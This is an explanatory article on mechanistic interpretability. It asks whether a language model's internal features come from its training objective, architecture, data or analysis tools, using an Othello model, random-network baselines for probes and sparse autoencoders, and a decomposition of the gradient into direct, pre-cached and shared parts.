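# Whether a language model's internal features come from its training objective or from something else

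## What it means to ask where a feature came from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose the architecture, the training data and the quantity that training should reduce. An automatic procedure then sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Nobody writes the steps by which the model computes that output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, examine finished models to identify these steps. They often find features, which are internal signals that rise and fall with some property of the text, such as the last digit of a number, the position of the pieces in a board game, or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

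Researchers can find a feature without knowing why training produced it. They usually assume that it made the model better at its training task, which is often a reasonable guess. But a feature may also help predict a word several positions ahead rather than the next one, remain from an early stage of training, or result from the way developers built the network. In some cases the pattern comes from the method researchers used to look for it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most interpretability work describes what a model computes but not why the computation developed.

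### Basic terms

The board game Othello provides a compact example. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The arrangement of the discs therefore determines which moves are legal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a small language model on randomly generated Othello games, written as lists of up to 60 moves such as C4, C3, D3. The model received only these lists, not a picture of the board.

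A token is the unit in which a model handles text. In ordinary language it is a word or a piece of a word, and in the Othello lists each token names one square. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow, after every token in a sequence. Its error at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training objective is the average of this loss over all positions in all games. Suppose eight moves are legal and the program generating the games picks among them with equal probability. The best possible prediction gives each move a probability of 1/8, for an average loss of 2.08. All a model needs to know about the board to make that prediction is which moves are legal.

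Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, moves each of them a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest such rule, stochastic gradient descent,

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is a small step size and the gradient comes from a small random sample of the data. Developers often save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is a checkpoint. The objective contains no term for any feature, and nobody labels the squares of the board for the model. Whatever represents them in the finished network got there through these updates, or was already present in the random weights with which training began.

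The transformer is the dominant architecture for language models. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum. If h₀ is the vector for the token itself, then after layer ℓ the residual stream is

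h = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionℓ + MLPℓ).

The network uses the same weights at every position, and no position has access to the tokens that come after it.

Rofin and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the residual stream, given by a vector w. Its strength at a position is the inner product w · h. For example, the C4 feature is a direction whose strength is high when the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move, and low otherwise. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to influence the model's behaviour, but they allow it to have a more complicated shape than a straight line. Rofin and colleagues' definition is better suited to questions of origin because it includes directions that formed in training but that nothing later in the network uses.

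Researchers often find such directions with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a known property from the activations, the numbers inside the running network. For the C4 feature, a researcher replays many games, records h and the true owner of C4 at each move, and fits w so that w · h predicts the owner. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. A latent is only a candidate feature, since someone still has to look at the inputs that activate it and judge what it tracks.

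Ablation means removing something to see what changes. To ablate the C4 feature in a finished model, a researcher subtracts from h its component along w,

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w,

and lets the remaining layers run on h′. If the probabilities of moves that depend on C4 shift, the later layers were probably using the feature. If nothing shifts, the case stays open, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else. Researchers can also ablate part of the training process, by blocking some of the gradient and training the model again.

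### Objective, function and origin

To say that a feature comes from the training objective is to make a claim about how the model's weights came to be what they are. The objective is a quantity that the optimizer reduces during training, whereas a goal would be something that the finished model's own computations steer towards. A model can have a training objective without having a goal. The Othello objective rewards accurate probabilities for random legal moves and gives no credit for winning, so training on games is no reason to think that the model tries to win. Nor does the objective imply that the model represents its own loss and tries to lower it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) stresses that the objective reveals little about how a model meets it. For example, one network might store frequent sequences of moves, and another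 might reconstruct the board.

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI, following an earlier adaptation to machines by Rahwan and colleagues. For the C4 feature, the mechanism is the attention and MLP computations that work out who owns C4 from the list of moves. Its development is when the direction appeared during training and which updates built it. Its function is what the later layers use it for, such as ruling out illegal moves. Evolution has a less exact counterpart, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* takes to concern the incentives that shaped the dominant models. A more testable question is whether larger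 models, or models with another architecture, develop the same feature when trained on the same games.

Asking where a feature came from mainly means asking how it developed, and a full account of its mechanism and function can leave that open. Some philosophers, however, define function by origin. On the view that Beckmann and Queloz describe, and that Mollo and Millière have applied to language models, an internal state has the function of representing something because training selected it for that effect. In this sense, nobody can establish a feature's function without knowing its history. It is simpler to use "function" to mean what the feature does in the finished model, and to treat the reason it formed as a separate question.

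Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only the final checkpoint risk confusing what a structure does now with why it developed. As in biology, a structure's existence doesn't show that it has a purpose. It may have had a use once and lost it, like the human tailbone. It may also have been a precondition for something else, or a side effect that was never useful. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they pick up more linguistic structure later. Researchers could mistake a leftover from the early phase for a working part of the finished model.

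Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite an example of a vestigial structure. Neurons that respond to a single output class once seemed like promising units of explanation. Leavitt and Morcos then found that these neurons harm a network's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues found that they were left over from early training. This is good evidence that vestigial structures exist, but it comes from classifiers and doesn't show how common they are among the features of language models.

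Saphra's group ran into this problem when they trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds. The finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Either the training runs had become trapped in separate regions, or some runs were simply slower and would join the better cluster in time. The group needed intermediate checkpoints to tell these explanations apart. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some others moved to a better one.

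In the same essay she concedes that a causal claim requires an intervention as well as watching checkpoints, and that some claims need no history at all, such as the claim that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property. Her later remark to Quanta Magazine (2025), "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," is too strong by that standard. A researcher can establish what the C4 feature does now by ablating it, but needs its history to establish why it is there.

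A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it recovers. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. So even if a probe can recover the owner of C4, later layers may not use that information. If they do, that use still may not be why the feature formed during training.

### Signals, constraints and artifacts

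The loss supplies a signal through the gradient, which strengthens the computation behind a better reading of C4 whenever that reading would improve a prediction. This signal can reach the feature's weights through the next prediction, through later predictions, or by routes that don't pass through the feature. Other factors limit which features training can produce. Without attention, each position would have access only to its own token, so training could not produce a feature that depends on earlier moves. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split "C4" into "C" and "4", the model would predict half a move at a time and might keep its board information at different positions. The optimizer affects which of many equally good sets of weights training reaches.

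The data determine both which predictions produce a loss and which shortcuts work. In a collection of games where the disc on C4 never changed colour, a record of who first played there would work as well as a record of who owns it, and a probe could not distinguish them on those games. Shared weights are also a mixed case. They are part of the architecture, but they carry signal from one move to another, so an update that improves the reading of C4 at move 20 changes the computation at move 40.

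Asking where a feature came from presupposes that the feature belongs to the model. Biderman and colleagues ask which of the structures that researchers report are surface patterns in the input, which reflect the model's processing, and which exist mainly in the researchers' minds. This is a practical worry because SAEs yield plausible-looking latents even on untrained networks with random weights.

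### Two meanings of "caused by"

"The next-token loss caused the C4 feature" can mean either that the feature would be absent without that loss or that the loss contributed measurably to its formation. Rofin and colleagues test the first meaning by training models with part of the training signal removed, which they call intervention. They test the second by measuring how far each part of the signal moved the feature during an ordinary training run, which they call attribution.

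Philosophers make the same distinction. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall uses "dependence" for cases where the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and "production" for cases where the cause helps bring about the effect. In one of his examples, heavy April rain keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since otherwise no forest would have been left to burn, but the rain did not produce the fire. Production can also occur without dependence. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe Suzy and Billy, whose rocks strike a window at the same moment. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet each throw is arguably a cause.

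A small calculation shows how two training signals can each contribute substantially to a feature without either being necessary. Let s be the strength of the C4 feature, which starts at 0 and is most useful for every prediction at 1. Suppose the loss on the next move increases s at a rate of 3(1 − s), and the loss on later moves increases it at a rate of 1(1 − s). Together they bring s to 1, with 75% of the growth coming from the next move and 25% from later moves. If a researcher removes either signal and trains again, the other still brings s to 1, but more slowly.

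Now let the strength be a product, s = u × v. Here u is the weight of an attention step that brings earlier moves forward, v is the weight of a later step that works out who owns C4, and both start at 0. Early in training, some other need, such as avoiding occupied squares, raises u to 1. During that phase s stays at 0, because v is 0. The loss on moves that depend on C4 then raises v to 1, and s rises with it. The early signal has a share of zero in the growth of s. Yet without it the feature does not form, because the gradient on v is proportional to u, and with u at 0 nothing moves v. (Real networks start from small random weights rather than exact zeros, so in practice the feature might arrive late instead of never.)

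Assigning each cause a share of the credit also requires separating their contributions. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. We can tell which contributes more because a separate law gives the size of each force. But according to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), the effects of genes and environment on one individual's trait are so entangled that it makes no sense to single out either for credit, although one may account for more of the variation across a population.

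Within one step of plain gradient descent, the contributions of different training signals to the gradient simply add up. But over a whole run, every step starts from weights that all the earlier signals shaped together, and the architecture is not one of the terms in the sum. The share of a feature credited to one factor therefore describes the run that took place, and is a poor guide to what would happen in a run without that factor.

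Research on training data has the same ambiguity. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. They add that published work often confuses the two.

### The candidate causes

More than one of the causes below can apply to the same feature.

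| Candidate cause | How it could give rise to the C4 feature | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the next token | The owner of C4 affects which moves are legal now | Measured share of the feature's growth; ablation in the finished model |
| Loss on later tokens | Later positions read C4 through attention | Training with gradients from later positions blocked; measured share |
| Weights shared across positions | The network learns the computation where C4 matters and runs it everywhere | Training with separate weights for different positions; measured share |
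| Data | The games make the owner of C4 informative | Training on altered data; estimates of the influence of single examples |
| Architecture and tokenizer | They decide what the network can compute, and at which position | Training with one design choice changed |
| Optimizer | It favours some low-loss solutions over others | Training with the same data and objective under another optimizer |
| Later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) | It adds the feature or reshapes an existing one | Comparison of checkpoints from before and after |
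| The tool that found the feature | The probe or SAE produces the pattern itself | The same tool on networks with random weights |

Much of this evidence requires retraining a model, often several times, which is practical for an Othello model but rarely for a large language model. After studying small networks, Rofin and colleagues examined Google's language model Gemma 2. They had only its finished weights, so their conclusions about it apply to the region around the final model rather than to the whole course of its training.

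## Comparisons with untrained models and random dictionaries

A researcher should check that training produced the C4 feature before working out how much of it is due to the next move and how much to later moves. In a network with random weights, each move has its own random vector, and attention mixes the vectors of earlier moves into the current position. A linear probe can partly unmix them, so it may predict who owns C4 better than chance even though the network is untrained. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the training loss isn't needed to explain the result.

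### Null models

A null model is a comparison case in which the supposed cause is absent. When the supposed cause is training, researchers usually repeat the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the result is the same, then the data, the architecture or the analysis tool is enough to produce it, and otherwise training contributed something.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis showed significant brain activity. The AI version uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several components of the activations across its layers correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. A routine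 correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. Results that beat chance comfortably but don't beat a randomized network are harder to deal with.

Researchers using probes met this problem early. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Conneau and colleagues in 2018 and Hewitt and Manning in 2019 found that probes recover information with high accuracy from randomized embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). One response was the control task, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict these labels. They then credit the model only with the amount by which the probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A probe flexible enough to memorize arbitrary labels will do well on both. Other researchers limited the probe's complexity or used ablation to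 check whether the model relied on the information.

Current advice is to choose the null model to suit the claim. Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether the probe is too flexible. Randomizing the weights of a single block tests whether that block matters, and comparing with a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the feature depends on later training. Randomly rotating the residual stream preserves everything a linear probe can read but scrambles the individual coordinates, so it is a good test of claims about particular neurons. Most of these checks take little compute because they need no retraining.

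Earlier work reported that the members of a category form a regular geometric shape, a polytope, in a language model's representation space. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same geometry for random sets of concepts, so the shape by itself is not evidence that the model learned the category.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs are especially vulnerable to this problem because a researcher who interprets their latents afterwards can count any regularity as a success. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first posted the paper in January 2025 under a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

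They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with the random weights from which its training started
- a re-randomized model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each trained weight matrix
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

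In the noise control, no token has a consistent vector, so there should be nothing for an SAE to find. The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them automatically. A large language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read the passages that activated a latent most strongly and wrote a description of what the latent responds to. The same model then used the description in two tests. In fuzzing, it saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In detection, it judged which passages activated the latent at all. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

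In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs' reconstruction quality was often similar too. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text or changing the dictionary size made little difference. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately poor SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their latents received about the same interpretability scores. So even large differences in SAE quality have little effect on the score.

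What did separate the trained models was how closely each latent was tied to a single token. Let p(t) be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most. The entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

is 0 for a latent that responds to one token only, and 2.30 for a latent that responds equally to ten. In the trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower, and did not rise in this way.

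In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one latent in layer 12 is active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis clubs, medical simulators and running shoes. In a re-randomized version, a latent in layer 20 is active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Both latents respond to a spelling regardless of its meaning. Such latents are usually easy to describe, which is how a random network can get a good score.

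High entropy alone means little, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. When Heap and colleagues plotted each latent separately, the latents of the random networks became harder to explain as their activity spread over more tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. A refusal feature would have to be like this, because people can word a harmful request in many ways, so a random network is a demanding comparison for it. Training may have had little to do with a latent that responds to one word, since the random networks' latents were also easier to explain when they were active on few tokens.

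### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both of which rely on superposition. In superposition, a vector encodes more features than it has dimensions, and the features stay readable because only a few are active at once.

One hypothesis is that text already has this structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. After multiplication by any weight matrix W, the vector is

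Wx = (WD)z + W·noise.

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can look for the new directions just as it would for the old ones. Language fits this account because a given word occurs rarely and usually has much the same meaning each time.

The other hypothesis is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed both this data and unstructured random noise through a small random MLP. Before the MLP, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the structured data than the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the MLP's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors from real language also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through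 a random MLP. The experiments support both hypotheses, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer.

On either account, the SAE has found something real in the activations. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. The "trainers" latent is a feature of the activations. It arises because the tokenizer gives the word its own token, the architecture passes that token's vector along, and the word recurs in the text. Some number patterns have a similar origin, since they are already present in raw token counts.

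### Evidence that trained models do differ

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and got a different result. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, once with its trained weights and once with its random weights from step 0, before training. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on most of the tests that use labelled concepts. In one of these tests, sparse probing, a researcher picks the few latents that best separate texts with some property, such as being about a nurse, from other texts, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. The SAEs on the random model did about as well as, or worse than, single values read directly from the residual stream.

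Karvonen and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the whole residual stream, without an SAE. These probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Because probes can do that well on an untrained model, only the ten-point difference is evidence that the trained model learned these concepts.

Two other results deserve less weight than the sparse probing result. The trained model scored higher on spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier. The random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting the latents for one category harms only that category. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited both tests and advises against using either. On artificial data with known features, the spurious-correlation test ranked a perfect dictionary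 below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and scores on the perturbation test could fall as an SAE trained. Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well.

The two groups don't disagree much about automatic descriptions either. Karvonen and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the trained model, and they suggest that part of the difference from Heap and colleagues may be because they used detection instead of fuzzing. That can't explain much, because Heap and colleagues also ran detection and again found similar scores.

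Two earlier studies found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by its interpretability scores. This fits with the wider gap in small Pythia models. In 2024 a team that also included Karvonen found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that board games differ from language. A rare word usually stands for a specific idea, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and no single token corresponds to it. The same should hold for Othello. A latent that responds to the token C4 detects a move to that square, but who owns the square later depends on the moves that follow.

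### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their comparison therefore tests the SAE and does not directly show what training did to the model.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs were set to match, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. The team measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the SAE reproduces, and counted how many true directions had a closely matching latent.

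When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). TopK, which uses the same number of active latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic setting with some features far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

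An SAE can therefore reproduce its input well with the wrong features. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real model, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. On a real language model, however, TopK did no better against random baselines than the other designs.

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions alongside each normal SAE. Each version restricted either the encoder, which computes how active each latent is, or the decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The first had a frozen decoder, whose directions were random and never changed. The second had a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a frozen encoder, whose random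 weights fixed what each latent responds to but not its threshold.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
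|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three of the random scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and each did worse on the other's test.

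Some of these gaps are also too small to measure reliably. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The estimate for automatic interpretability is 0.016 with the benchmark's usual sample of 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and three layers with three runs each. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

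The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is fully trained in both decoder baselines. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move partway towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of these directions being able to reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which effectively rules out a close match. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

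The frozen encoder is the cleanest test of what a latent responds to, and it did noticeably worse than the other baselines. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, though some seemed to track abstract ideas. The other baselines did well, which shows that a good average on these tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

### Testing one feature

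All of these scores are averages over many latents, so neither a high average nor a random baseline that matches it shows whether a particular latent is meaningful. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

A claim about a single feature needs its own comparison. To test whether training produced a feature for who owns square C4, a researcher could fit the same probe to the trained Othello model and to 20 networks with different random weights. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of giving the best accuracy. With an SAE, the researcher should search each network separately for the latent that best predicts the owner of C4, because the best of many thousands of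 latents will look good partly by chance.

The size of the difference matters as well as its statistical significance. If a probe scores 84% on the random networks and 94% on the trained model, training accounts for the other ten points, and an explanation of the feature's origin should focus on those. The comparison can't show how much of that gain comes from the loss on the next move and how much from the loss on later moves, because the random networks were trained on neither.

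## How predicting the next token can create features that do not help predict it

At many points in a game of Othello, changing the owner of the disc on C4 would not change which moves are legal. A model could ignore C4 and still give every legal move the right probability, so the loss on the next move does not seem to reward tracking that disc. Rofin and colleagues could still recover the owners of such discs from their trained model better than chance, though less accurately than the owners of discs that did affect the next move.

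Language models also compute information before it is needed. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes models that apply a rule to some data in a prompt and store the conclusion at later positions in the prompt, before the token where they give a decision. The experimenters reversed the conclusion by changing one token of the rule and leaving the data the same. Copying the activations at those later positions from one run to another carried over essentially the whole reversed decision, while copying the activations of the changed token itself had almost no effect.

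In ordinary text, this kind of preparation doesn't seem to reach far. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes on the residual stream to predict the token several positions ahead. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they no longer clearly beat a baseline that uses only token frequency. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to find paths carried a good deal of information about upcoming steps, while models trained on artificial grammars carried information mainly about the next few tokens.

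A probe's success at predicting later tokens may also be weaker evidence of planning than it seems. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably guess many of its later tokens, although the task needs no planning.

### Next-token-useless features

Rofin and colleagues call a feature next-token-useless if some optimal predictor of the immediate next token doesn't compute it. In Othello, they count the feature for a disc as useful at a given move only if flipping that disc would change the set of legal moves. The feature for the disc on C4 can therefore be useless at move 20 and become useful at move 21.

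The definition is informal and, taken literally, very broad. An enormous table listing the right probabilities for every possible sequence of moves would predict optimally without computing the board. "Useless" here means that a perfect predictor could do without the feature, but a small network may still benefit from it. For example, it may have to compute who owns C4 before it can determine that C4 doesn't affect the prediction.

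Training can create features that do not help predict the next token mostly because it reduces the loss at all positions together. Attention lets later positions use the activations of earlier ones, and the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) pointed out in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that gradients flow back along the same connections. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve later predictions. According to janus, a model will give up some accuracy on the next token if this helps enough with later ones.

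### Splitting the gradient

Rofin and colleagues turn this observation into an exact division of the gradient. They pick one layer and one position i, such as layer 3 at move 20. Let r be the residual stream vector there, and let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The total loss L is the sum of all the Lⱼ. (Using the average instead would only multiply everything by a constant.)

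The division relies on an operation called stop-gradient, which leaves a number unchanged when the network runs but treats it as a constant when the computer calculates derivatives. Write Sⱼ for the loss Lⱼ with a stop-gradient on r. The two losses have the same value, but the gradient of Sⱼ leaves out every path that runs through r. The difference ∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ is therefore the part of the signal that reaches the weights through r. The three parts are:

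direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Sᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ), over all j > i

shared = Σ ∇Sⱼ, over all j

The direct part comes from the prediction of move 21, made at move 20, and passes through the vector at move 20. The pre-cached part comes from predictions of later moves, which use that vector through attention. The shared part bypasses the vector but can still change it, because the network uses the same weights at every position.

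The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to exactly the whole gradient, at any layer and position. Positions before i have no access to r, so ∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ is zero for them. The direct and pre-cached parts therefore add up to Σ∇Lⱼ − Σ∇Sⱼ over all positions. Adding the shared part, Σ∇Sⱼ, gives Σ∇Lⱼ, which is the whole gradient.

The terms would cancel whatever Sⱼ stood for. The parts have a meaning because, by the chain rule, ∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ equals the effect of the weights on r multiplied by the effect of r on Lⱼ.

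### A worked example

Take a network with one trainable weight, a, and two positions with inputs x₁ and x₂. The weight produces an internal value at each position:

h₁ = a·x₁ and h₂ = a·x₂

The prediction at position 1 is u·h₁, and the prediction at position 2 is h₂ + v·h₁. The factor v acts as attention, since it lets the prediction at position 2 use h₁. Each loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and its target. Suppose x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, a = 0.5 and the targets are 0 and 3, with u fixed at 0 and v fixed at 1.

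Because u is 0, h₁ has no effect on the first prediction, which is 0 and already correct. The second prediction is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is too low by 1.5. The parts of the gradient for h₁ are:

- direct: the first loss gives 0 × u × x₁ = 0
- pre-cached: the second loss, through h₁, gives −1.5 × v × x₁ = −1.5
- shared: the second loss, through h₂, gives −1.5 × x₂ = −3

They add up to −4.5. Differentiating the second loss, ½(3a − 3)², confirms this, since its derivative is 3(3a − 3), which equals −4.5 when a = 0.5. Because the derivative is negative, gradient descent increases a, and h₁ grows with it even though h₁ does not help the prediction at its own position.

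Blocking the pre-cached path leaves the shared part, −3. To remove that as well, give each position its own weight, a₁ and a₂, both starting at 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one update has these effects:

| Training | Gradient on the weight that produces h₁ | h₁ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4.5 | 0.95 |
| Pre-cached path blocked | −3 | 0.80 |
| Separate weights, path open | −1.5 | 0.65 |
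| Separate weights, path blocked | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last case h₁ never changes, but the second position makes up for it. a₂ rises to 1.25, so the prediction becomes 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. All four versions eventually reach a loss of zero, so the final loss alone does not show how differently h₁ developed.

If x₂ is 0 instead, position 2's prediction depends only on h₁, and the shared part of the gradient disappears. The prediction is 0.5, the error is −2.5, and the whole gradient of −2.5 is pre-cached. If we block that path, a never changes from 0.5, even though both positions use the same weight.

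The two versions of the example match the roles Rofin and colleagues give the two indirect parts. The shared part can carry a feature from a position where it is useful to one where it isn't. If a feature doesn't help predict the next token at any position, the shared part has nothing to carry over, so training can favor the feature only through the pre-cached part. This matters for computations that need two steps of attention, where the first step prepares something that only the second step uses.

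### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and compared two explanations for why activations at one position help with later predictions. The pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes features for later use even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that are best for the current prediction happen to be the ones that later predictions need.

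Wu and colleagues arrange the gradient in a table. The entry in row i and column j is the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights as used at position i. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* explains an entry as how the loss at j responds to a slight change in the weights used at position i, with the weights used at every other position unchanged. Since information only flows forward, every entry with j earlier than i is zero. The diagonal entries, where i = j, improve the current prediction, while entries with j later than i are the signal for pre-caching. In the original worked example, the diagonal entries are 0 and −3, and the off-diagonal entry is −1.5.

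To show that pre-caching can happen, Wu and colleagues designed a task that rewards it. At each position, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is either on or off. If the switch is off, the target is xₙ itself. If it is on, the target is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The value of sin(10xₙ) therefore never helps predict the target at position n, but computing it there can help at later positions. The first layer can compute one sine at each position, and the second layer can add up the last ten. Otherwise, the second layer would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

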